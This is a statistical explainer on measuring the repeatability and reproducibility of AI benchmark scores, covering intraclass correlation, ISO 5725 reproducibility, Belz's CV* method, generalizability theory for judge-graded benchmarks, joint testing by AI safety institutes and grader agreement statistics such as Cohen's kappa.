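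EP12 does not extend to tests with more than two categories, so it offers no method for a judge's grades from 1 to 5.

### A benchmark of 100 items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items. A model always passes 40 of them, always fails 30 and passes the remaining 30 half the time. Its expected score is 40 + 15, or 55%.

Only the 30 uncertain items contribute to the variation between runs. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the average over all items is

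within-item variance = 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075

The items also differ from one another. The variance of their pass rates (1, 0 and 0.5) around the mean of 0.55 is

between-item variance = 0.40 × 1² + 0.30 × 0.5² − 0.55² = 0.1725

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a form of the reliability coefficient, here the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

ICC = 0.1725 ÷ (0.1725 + 0.075) = 0.70

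An evaluator does not know the pass rates in advance but can estimate the within-item variance by running each item twice. About 15 of the 30 uncertain items will pass once and fail once. The formula for duplicate measurements, Σd² ÷ 2n, then gives 15 ÷ 200, or 0.075.

Benchmark accuracy concerns only these 100 items, so only the within-item variance matters. The repeatability standard deviation of the score is √(0.075 ÷ 100), or 2.7 percentage points, for one run and 1.2 points for the average of five runs.

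For generalized accuracy, which extends to new items of the same kind, the between-item variance also matters:

standard error = √[(between-item variance + within-item variance ÷ runs) ÷ items]

| Runs per item | Repeatability standard deviation (points) | Standard error for new items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.2 |

Running each item five times instead of once reduces the standard error for new items only from 5.0 to 4.3, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.2. The evaluator could also reach 4.3 by running 132 items once each, instead of collecting 500 answers.

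Treating the 500 answers from five runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too large for a repeat of the same benchmark and about half what it should be for new items.

### How much repetition improves a real coding benchmark

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) made this calculation with real models. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. They used the site's own software to check whether each program passed. They set the temperature to 0.3 where the provider allowed it.

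They calculated a "variance ceiling", the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score as an estimate for new problems:

ceiling = 1 + within-item variance ÷ between-item variance

This ceiling equals 1 ÷ ICC, or 1.43 in the 100-item example. Zhou and colleagues excluded two models with inconsistent settings, and the median ceiling for the other 14 was 1.34. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only about 14% for the median model and by less than a quarter for the model with the highest ceiling, 1.71.

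The ceiling was low because most problems were easy or too hard for a given model. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The ceiling would be higher on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty, or at a higher temperature if that made the models less consistent.

Treating all the runs as independent led to the same two errors as in the example. The intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking.

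Repetition makes more sense if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per item as

√[(within-item variance × cost of a new item) ÷ (between-item variance × cost of one run)]

In the 100-item example, if writing and checking a new item costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per item is about five. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs per item to estimate the variances, then spending the rest of the budget on more items. That is good advice for estimating average ability on new problems, but finding the items that a model passes only sometimes still takes more runs.

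### Why a higher ICC does not mean a steadier model

The ICC depends on which items the evaluator chose, just as the reliability of a glucose test depends on which patients take it. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 30 items that the model always fails with 30 that it always passes. The model is as consistent as before. It still passes 30 other items half the time, so the within-item variance is still 0.075 and the repeatability standard deviation is still 2.7 points. But the between-item variance falls to 0.0525 because the items now differ less, and the ICC drops from 0.70 to 0.41.

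Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed using the ICC to measure how consistently agents perform. They ran models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.304 and GPT-5 had 0.629, which they interpreted as a large gain in consistency.

The paper's own figures suggest the opposite. The within-item variances, calculated from the published between-item variances, were about 0.09 for GPT-5 and about 0.04 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o looked consistent mainly because it failed nearly every time. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could solve some questions and not others, which greatly increased the differences between items.

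Two models in Zhou and colleagues' study show the same effect. The table gives their results with the more detailed prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Score | Within-item variance | Between-item variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, hardest GAIA questions | 44.2% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding problems | 53.3% | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.83 |
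| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding problems | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally repeatable, with a standard deviation of about 2 points in the score from a single benchmark run. Gemini had the lower ICC because it solved most of the problems, so its scores varied less from problem to problem.

An agent that learns to solve every item reliably would have almost no variance between or within items, so its ICC could take nearly any value. A gain in accuracy can therefore be trustworthy even if the ICC does not improve, contrary to what Mustahsan and colleagues argue. Their recommendation to report the within-item variance as well is better. However, their own within-item variances include some variation that did not come from the models' answers. A judge graded the answers, and they did not test its consistency. They also counted runs that hit the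 two-minute time limit as wrong.

The number of runs also affects the ICC. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. With few runs, chance makes the items' average scores look more different than they are. Zhou and colleagues' method subtracts this extra variance, but Mustahsan and colleagues' method does not.

Medical researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure test-retest reliability. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) gave five chatbots 100 prescriptions containing 270 known errors, then repeated the test 24 hours later in fresh sessions. The ICCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.949, which they classed as good or excellent.

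ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, was quite consistent, with an ICC of 0.936, but found only 45% of the errors in the first round. Kimi had a slightly higher ICC, 0.949, and found 70%.

The ICCs may also be high partly because the prescriptions contained different numbers of errors. Huang and colleagues scored each prescription by the number of errors a chatbot found, so a prescription with many errors could score higher in both rounds than one with a single error. A hospital would probably learn more from the number of errors that a chatbot caught in one round and missed in the other. The study also had only one round on each day, so it cannot separate changes between days from the variation a user would see by asking again immediately.

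### Agents and rare severe failures

Agents' runs have more chances to diverge, since an early mistake can affect every later step. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshifts from images. The agents had to find and run specialist models that other scientists had published. The researchers ran each of 432 configurations five times per task, for a total of 8,640 runs. The configurations differed in the underlying model, the time limit and the instructions, among other things.

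About 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, and the rest came from differences between configurations. This figure covers three of the tasks and only runs that the researchers considered genuine attempts. Including all completed runs raised the share to about 61%.

They separated the genuine attempts because an analysis of variance squares each deviation, so a few terrible runs can dominate the result. Suppose 19 runs score about 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and one run uses the wrong method and scores −2. The standard deviation of all 20 is 0.62, about twenty times as large, although 95% of the runs agree closely. A normal distribution fits such results poorly, and a user who saw only the standard deviation might think every run was unreliable.

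Wiedmann and colleagues therefore report how often a completed run scores clearly better than a trivial answer would, and how much scores vary among the runs that do. Only 0.5% of completed runs fell short of this threshold when agents had to identify promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene, but 54% did on redshift estimation. The researchers also report the variance with the failed runs included, because excluding runs by their outcome can bias the estimate. Runs that exceeded the time limit, 19% of the total, received no score and need a separate figure.

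A laboratory would not normally exclude a wildly wrong glucose result from a precision study unless it found a cause, such as a clot in the sample. An AI evaluator has even less reason to exclude severe failures, because they may be what users most need to know about. Reporting these failures separately keeps them visible and prevents them from obscuring how repeatable the other runs are.

Five runs per configuration were enough for some tasks but not others. For promoters, the 95% interval around a configuration's average score was about ±13% of the gap between the trivial and reference scores. For redshifts it was about ±92%, so five runs gave little information about most configurations.

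The 54% is one minus an ICC, with configurations in place of items, so it depends on which configurations the researchers chose. Some agents received no help beyond the task description, and others received a full recipe. On redshift estimation, about nine in ten of the completed runs without help failed the hurdle, while every completed run with the recipe reproduced the reference score. If Wiedmann and colleagues had tested only configurations with similar instructions, the differences between configurations would have been smaller, and repetition would probably have accounted for a larger share of the variance.

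## Measuring reproducibility across prompts, software and laboratories

A team that runs a benchmark ten times on its own computers does not learn how far the score would move if another team ran it. Laboratories study this kind of variation with ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods. Several laboratories measure portions of one sample, each of them several times. The standard treats every result as the sum of an overall average, a bias that belongs to the laboratory, and a random error that changes with each measurement. The variances of the last two add up:

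reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

An error in one laboratory's calibrator shifts all its results together, but across many laboratories such biases differ, so they show up as scatter.

Suppose five teams each run a model on the same benchmark four times. Within each team the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the five team averages have a standard deviation of 2.5. Some of the spread between the averages is random error that remains after only four runs, so the between-team variance is 2.5² − 1.5² ÷ 4, or 5.7. Adding the repeatability variance of 2.25 gives a reproducibility variance of 7.9. The reproducibility standard deviation is therefore 2.8 points, almost twice the within-team standard deviation. Averaging more runs would reduce only the repeatability part, so the average of 100 runs by a single team would still have a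 standard deviation of 2.4 points.

### Choosing the conditions to vary

Moving a blood sample to another laboratory changes the staff, instrument and reagents at once, whereas someone evaluating an AI model can often change test conditions, such as the prompt or software, one at a time.

| Condition | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Other instructions that ask for the same thing |
| Scoring software | Another program that sends the items, extracts the answers and scores them |
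| Scaffold | Another program that gives an agent its tools and manages the steps of a long task |
| Judge | Another model that grades the answers |
| Provider | Another company that serves the same model snapshot |
| Team | Other people, who write the code from the same description |

Changing the prompt, software or laboratory can change a model's score substantially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to collect AI test results in one format, cites the case of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta. It scored 63.7% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU with one scoring program and 48.8% with another. The project also found two programs that reported different quantities as "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.5 on one text when the program averaged over tokens and 8.8 when it averaged over words. The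 two programs had different measurands, so the difference between their results is not scatter.

The evaluator should vary the conditions that will differ for the people who rely on the result. If a company sells an agent with one fixed scaffold, other scaffolds are irrelevant to its customers, but a claim about the underlying model should hold for more than one scaffold.

The evaluator has to finalize the list of conditions before seeing the results of changing them. Three light rewordings of a prompt will usually produce less scatter than three prompts from different teams, yet an evaluator could report either as "reproducibility across prompts". An evaluator who settles the list afterwards can also drop the one judge or prompt that worsens the figure, and can usually find a plausible reason to do so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators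 to define in advance what they are measuring. They should record any later change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Readers can rarely work out the test conditions later. In the database Batzner and colleagues compiled, 98% of the results do not identify the platform that served the model.

### Belz's method for language processing

Researchers in natural language processing have used "reproducibility" in many senses. Belz, in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (2022), compared several definitions and found that no two fully agreed and none entirely matched metrology's. Belz proposed adopting the definitions in the International vocabulary of metrology unchanged. Each reproduction then adds a score to a set, and the researcher calculates how much the scores vary under stated conditions instead of only judging whether the reproduction succeeded.

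A numerical measure of reproducibility is useful because research teams can judge similar results differently. In an example from *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022), four teams repeated a study of software that grades essays. All four found similarly large differences from the original scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

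The full procedure has two phases. In the first, the researcher repeats the measurement with every known condition the same. If the scores scatter more than they should, some condition probably varied unnoticed, so the researcher looks for it, holds it constant and repeats the measurement. In the second phase, the researcher deliberately changes some conditions and calculates the scatter again.

Belz estimates the effect of changing the conditions by subtracting the coefficient of variation (CV) under fixed conditions from the CV under varied ones. This is not quite right under the ISO 5725 model, which adds variances rather than standard deviations. If the CV is 3% under fixed conditions and 5% under varied ones, the changes contribute √(5² − 3²), or 4%, not 2%.

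Reproductions are scarce, so Belz uses a version of the CV adapted to small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1 ÷ 4n) × s ÷ |mean|

Here n is the number of scores and s is their standard deviation, which Belz first divides by a correction factor because small samples tend to underestimate it. If a scale does not start at zero, its scores must be shifted so that the lowest possible score is zero.

For example, two groups of people rated the fluency of football reports written by a program named PASS. Their average ratings were 5.36 and 6.14 on a scale that starts at 1. Subtracting 1 so that the scale starts at 0 gives 4.36 and 5.14. The ordinary CV is 11.6%. Correcting the standard deviation raises it to 14.6%, and the factor (1 + 1 ÷ 8) raises it to a CV* of 16.4%. Even with these corrections, two scores are too few to estimate scatter reliably. The published 95% interval for this standard deviation runs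 from −3.26 to 4.65, although a standard deviation cannot be negative.

Belz and colleagues tested the method on 18 combinations of system and evaluation measure, using 116 scores in total. The systems were PASS, 11 versions of the essay grader and two programs that simplify text. For PASS, CV* was 13.2% for clarity, 16.4% for fluency and 6.1% for whether readers could tell which team a report favoured.

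Each essay grader had eight scores, and CV* can depend strongly on one of them. One version had a CV* of 17.0%. Seven of its scores lay between 0.658 and 0.693, and the eighth was 0.391. Without the eighth score, CV* would be about 2.5%. That score came from a team that had written its own code and divided the data differently, so nobody can tell from the numbers which change lowered it. For another version, the same team's score was 0.710, almost identical to the original 0.703. Researchers should publish the individual scores as well as CV*, because a reader who saw only the 17.0% could not tell whether the evaluation was generally unstable or one result was discrepant.

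In QRA++, the 2025 extension of this method, Belz added measures for results other than single scores. For a set of scores, the researcher calculates a correlation between experiments, and for labels, a measure of agreement such as kappa. For findings about which system is better, the researcher calculates the proportion of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both experiments. If repeating a comparison of three systems reverses one pair, the proportion is 2/3. Readers often care about the ranking, which may stay the same even when all the scores shift. However, this measure counts a reversal between two nearly equal systems as heavily as any other.

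QRA++ also has a standard list of experiment properties, such as the test data, the software, and the number and training of human raters. Some disagreement is expected between experiments that differ on these properties, but if two experiments match on all of them and still disagree, there may be a reproducibility problem. Belz acknowledges that there is no objective basis yet for choosing the properties, and that the choice determines how strict the assessment is.

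Belz infers from past reproductions that a CV* below about 12% for human evaluations, or below 1% for automatic measures, indicates good reproducibility when the outputs and all the listed properties are the same. These thresholds reflect what researchers have typically achieved, not how much scatter a user can tolerate.

### Why the CV misleads on percentages

Suppose a model's accuracy averages 90% across several laboratories, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The coefficient of variation (CV) is 2 ÷ 90, or 2.2%. If the laboratories report the same results as error rates, the average is 10% and the standard deviation is still 2 points, but the CV is 20%. Shifting the scale to start at zero does not remove this discrepancy, because accuracy and error rate both already start at zero.

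The choice between reporting accuracy and error rate can decide whether an evaluation meets Belz's 1% guideline. With an accuracy of about 90% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the coefficient of variation (CV) would be 0.6% for accuracy and 5% for the error rate. The CV suits glucose better because a concentration has a natural zero and no comparable upper limit, so there is no equivalent of the error rate to report. For benchmark scores, evaluators should give the mean and the standard deviation in percentage points.

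### Estimating several sources of variation at once

The ISO 5725 model has one term for everything that differs between laboratories. An evaluator who wants to know whether the prompt, the judge or the scaffold caused a difference in results needs a separate term for each. Educational researchers developed a method for this, called generalizability theory, to study exams, where a grade depends on the student, the questions and the examiner.

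In the simplest design every system answers every item under every prompt, and every judge grades every answer. The analysis then estimates a variance component for each condition and for each interaction between conditions. An interaction means that the effect of one condition depends on another. Batzner and colleagues give an example from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for agents:

| Model | Accuracy with Claude Code scaffold | Accuracy with CORE-Agent scaffold |
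|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The choice of scaffold reverses the ranking of the models, and neither scaffold is better for both. If one scaffold had lowered both scores by ten points, the comparison would have stayed the same. An evaluator comparing models therefore has to worry about interactions between scaffold and model.

Once evaluators know the variance components, they can calculate how precise a study would be with any number of items, prompts or judges, and choose a design before paying for it.

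The method can also show when a popular remedy, changing the model or prompt, will not work. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting strategies. They compared each rating with how much the teacher's pupils had learned over the year, and divided the squared error among transcripts, aspects, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so a school unhappy with the ratings would probably gain little by changing either. Some of the remaining error may come from noise in the measure of learning, which no model could remove.

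### Sizing a benchmark that a judge scores

Generalizability theory has an awkward consequence for benchmarks with open-ended answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed about 350,000 grades. The systems tested were mostly 42 combinations of a model and a prompt configuration. Nine judges each graded the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from four sets, including MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions.

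The three repeats are needed to tell whether a judge consistently overrates a particular answer or grades it differently each time. With only one grade per answer, the two look the same. Anand nearly lost this information because the service that passed requests to the judges was storing replies and reusing them. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, so the judges appeared perfectly repeatable.

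When two systems face the same items and judges, the difficulty of the items and the strictness of the judges cancel out of the comparison. The interactions with the system remain, along with the variation between repeats:

error variance = (system × item) ÷ items + (system × judge) ÷ judges + (system × item × judge) ÷ (items × judges) + (repeat) ÷ (items × judges × repeats)

Each bracketed name on top of a fraction stands for a variance component. The minimum detectable difference between two systems is approximately

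1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. The result is the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level. A true difference of this size would reach significance only about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives the true difference that would reach significance 80% of the time.

Only the second term, system × judge, lacks the number of items. It describes how much more one judge favours a particular system than other judges do. If a judge likes the long answers that one system writes, a thousand more questions will measure that preference more precisely but will not remove it. Anand's published components for MT-Bench give these approximate values, with one grade per answer:

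| Judges | Items | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.37 |

Adding a second judge helps about as much as adding 970 items. For a budget of 120 grades, Anand's best design for MT-Bench has 30 items, four judges and no repeats. Repeats help estimate the variance components in a pilot study but are a poor use of the main study's grading budget.

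The number of judges a benchmark needs depends on which models serve as judges. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge from a different provider. Anand measures reliability with a coefficient closely related to the ICC, for which 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With 30 items, MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach 0.8 if they resemble all nine, but only five if they resemble the six current models. One judge like those six is enough on two of the four question sets. Anand treats the six as the main panel and reports both sets of results. The two sets could give readers very different views of the benchmark, which is another reason to fix the list of judges in advance.

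The grading method matters more than the number of judges. On matched data, replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's own, which have a 10-point scale and reference answers for some questions, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better almost eliminated the system × judge component, but it introduced a bias toward whichever answer came first. The provider hardly mattered, since the difference between two copies of the same judge from different providers was at most 5% of the difference between different current models. An evaluator therefore cannot build an independent panel by buying one model from several companies.

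### Fixed and random conditions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies a related method to benchmarks with definite answers. The researchers tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

They used generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used for pass/fail results. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability p of a right answer as

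ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the item

A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. Counting errors instead of correct answers only changes the sign on this scale, which avoids the problem with the CV.

The statistical model is "mixed" because it can treat some quantities as fixed and others as random. The 22 language models are fixed because the evaluator wants to know about those particular models. The items are fixed for benchmark accuracy and random for generalized accuracy, where they represent a larger population of similar questions. A common shortcut calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for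 benchmark accuracy.

For generalized accuracy, mixed models produced estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The method also estimates how hard each item is. NIST found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

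Every other condition involves the same choice between fixed and random. Anand treats judges as random, so the minimum detectable difference applies to a claim that one system is better according to judges in general. If a researcher claims only that it is better according to one named judge, the system × judge component counts as part of the real difference, and the minimum for 80 MT-Bench items falls from 0.54 to about 0.25. That claim is easier to support but less interesting, because few users care what a particular judge prefers. Many published results would still fall below the minimum, as the 17 claimed improvements Anand found on MT-Bench had a median of only 0.17.

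The NIST analysis divides variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Estimating a between-laboratory component as well requires several laboratories to test the same model.

### Proficiency testing and the joint exercises

Clinical laboratories do this routinely through proficiency testing. The organiser divides a large, uniform batch of material among them, and they analyse it in the same way as patients' specimens. US rules forbid them to discuss their results with one another before the deadline. The target value comes from a better method or from the participants' own average, and a common score is

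z = (result − target) ÷ standard deviation set for the programme

If the target for glucose is 5.00 mmol/L and the standard deviation is 0.15, a laboratory that reports 5.48 has a z-score of 3.2. Organisers usually treat a z-score above 3 as a reason for the laboratory to look for a fault.

The closest equivalent in AI is a series of joint tests by government institutes. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Anyone can download this model, so it resembles a uniform batch of samples sent to several laboratories. If a model were available only through its developer, every team would have to use the same company's service, and the teams could not compare providers.

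On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the Singapore team measured a score of 89.9%, the UK team 94.8% and the US team 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two had used the same examples. The teams shared their code and records and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. The Singapore team's corrected score was 96.2%.

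The correction reduced the standard deviation among the three institutes from 3.4 to 0.9 points. The first figure estimates how far apart competent teams' results may be when they work separately, which is the variation that readers of their reports face. The second shows how closely the teams can agree after they align their methods. A proficiency programme would grade the first result and use the investigation to help the laboratory improve. The three institutes met weekly during testing, however, so even their first results were not fully independent. Both estimates are also very rough, because with three laboratories a 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

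The weakness of CV* also appears in real data. For the corrected GSM8K scores, CV* is 1.1% when calculated from the accuracies and 25% when calculated from the corresponding error rates.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes chose different prompts on purpose.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
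| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines the completeness and precision of the answers. The UK and US teams reported margins of only 0.3 to 0.4 points for their own scores, so almost all of the variation came from the change of team and prompt. The American prompt differed from the British one in both its reasoning and its instructions. Without a crossed design that tests every combination, the results do not show which difference raised the score.

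The network discussed registering experiments in advance to clarify methods. A third exercise, on agents, examined settings more systematically. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other participants mostly translated tasks and graded the results in their own languages. That part could therefore reveal differences between languages and graders more readily than between laboratories.

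In the other part, institutes tested two unnamed models, E and F, on computer security puzzles and changed one setting at a time. On the Intercode benchmark, E led F by 11 points with the standard prompt, by about 6 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and by 12 with one that included a worked example. Raising the temperature above 0.85 lowered E's success rate but had less effect on F. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because F's other settings restricted which tokens the software could draw. Two models at the same temperature may therefore not be under the same conditions, so an evaluator who varies temperature also needs to record the related settings.

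### Rerunning public results

Researchers can also check reproducibility without an organised exercise, by repeating a published evaluation. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks and results from Stanford University, includes each model's answers and scores. Batzner and colleagues reran three small, older models on 14 of its benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article about the project, reports that "the results aligned nicely" and that the team traced the exceptions to procedural faults. The detailed results are less clear-cut than this summary suggests.

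| Benchmark | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching | None of the 1,000 questions were the same | A newer version of a data-handling library |
| SyntheticReasoning, with the model Pythia | Official scores were zero, local scores were not | Software had cut the official answers to nothing |
| WikiFact | About 8% of scores disagreed | Probably random sampling |
| Several others | Some answers changed | Unknown |

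Entity-Matching tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same product. HELM selects the questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. But a newer version of the library changed the order of the table's rows, so the same seed selected different questions. The question numbers still matched, so anyone who compared results by number would have missed the change, as if two laboratories had received tubes with the same labels but different blood. The team found the problem by comparing the text of the questions.

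In the SyntheticReasoning case, HELM was set to end each answer at the first line break. When the official run sent questions to Pythia through an outside provider, every answer began with a line break, so there was no text left to score. The local run kept the answers, although both runs used a temperature of zero and nominally the same settings.

WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If an item has a pass rate of p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% for an item with a pass rate of 90%, and 100% for an item that the model never passes. Random sampling alone could therefore produce an overall agreement of 92%. The official records also contained one answer per question, while the local records contained five. A second local run would have tested the sampling explanation directly by showing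 how often two runs of the local setup disagree, which is what Belz's first phase is meant to measure.

Most of the remaining differences were in Pythia's answers. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software serving the model caused them, but the official records did not contain enough detail to separate this from differences in numerical precision or in the copy of the model.

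## Checking agreement between graders

Software can measure how similar a free-text answer is to a reference text, but similarity does not show whether the answer is good, so a person or a judge model has to grade it. Laboratories also rely on judgement when a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope and decides whether it contains cancer. The laboratory therefore has to check the pathologist's readings much as it would check an analyser's.

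An evaluator should check separately whether a grader agrees with itself, with other graders and with a trusted reference. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* calls agreement among one grader's repeated grades intra-rater reliability, and agreement between different graders inter-rater reliability. In laboratory terms, the first is repeatability and the second is a kind of reproducibility in which the grader is the condition that changes. Only a comparison with a reference can reveal a bias that all the graders share.

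Even trained people do not always score the same sample the same way twice. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored 15 samples on two days for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. The two readings matched in 95.9% of 4,441 cases when the cutoff for a positive result was 1%, and in 91.4% when it was 50%.

### Two tables with 90% agreement

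Raw agreement of this kind is hard to interpret because graders sometimes agree by luck. Two graders who guess at random between pass and fail will agree half the time, and with five equally likely grades they will agree a fifth of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without reading anything. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

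Suppose two graders each mark 200 outputs from model A and 200 from model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the output | 170 | 90 |
| Both fail it | 10 | 90 |
| Only grader 1 passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only grader 2 passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Each grader passes 90% of model A's outputs, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The graders agree on 90% of the outputs, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They also agree on 90% of model B's outputs, but each grader passes only half of them. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

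The graders may have been just as accurate with model A as with model B. If each grader independently mislabels 5.3% of outputs, they will disagree on about 10% of them, regardless of how many are good. On average, they will produce model A's table if about 95% of its outputs are truly good, and model B's if half are. The prevalence effect lowers kappa when one label is much more common than the other, even if the graders' error rates stay the same.

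*Towards a New Standard* gives a real example in which two pathologists examined breast tissue during surgery. They agreed on whether a specimen was suitable for assessment in 98.6% of 146 cases, with a kappa of 0.651. They agreed less often on whether it contained a tumour (97.3% of cases), but kappa was higher, at 0.942.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports two criticisms of kappa. Graders may pass nearly everything because nearly everything is good, and the formula makes no allowance for this. Graders also rarely guess the way the formula assumes. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which for two labels sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. AC1 is 0.88 for model A and 0.80 for model B, whereas kappa is higher for model B.

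AC1 also has a serious weakness. Suppose grader 2 stops reading and passes all 200 of model A's outputs, while grader 1 fails 20. Raw agreement is still 90%. Kappa drops to 0, but AC1 rises slightly to 0.89. An evaluator who relied on AC1 to check that the graders were catching bad outputs would be badly misled.

The low kappa for model A does reflect one real problem: when one grader fails an output, the other agrees only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for model B. The estimate is also less certain because it depends on so few failures. The 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.24 to 0.65 for model A and 0.72 to 0.88 for model B.

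Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the scale by Landis and Koch, which *Patterns of observer error in scoring macromorphoscopic traits for population affinity* reproduces, model A's 0.44 is "moderate" and model B's 0.80 is "substantial", although the same graders could have produced both. On another scale, in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*, any value of 0.75 or above is "excellent". These labels do not account for prevalence, the number of categories or the seriousness of a mistake. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that researchers cannot reliably compare kappas across studies.

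### More grades and more graders

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes sense for pass or fail but not for a rubric from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 matters less than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa assigns each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the grades:

weighted κ = 1 − observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance

With linear weights, a disagreement between grades of 1 and 5 counts four times as much as one between 4 and 5, and with quadratic weights it counts 16 times as much. The choice of weights can change the result considerably, so the evaluator should make it before seeing the grades.

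| Statistic | Graders | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories without an order, or pass/fail |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories |
| Fleiss kappa | More than two, or several runs of one judge | Categories without an order, with the same number of grades for every output |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Any type, with a suitable measure of distance; some grades may be missing |
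| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Any number | Numerical scores |

Krippendorff's alpha, like weighted kappa, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits large projects in which each person grades only some of the outputs.

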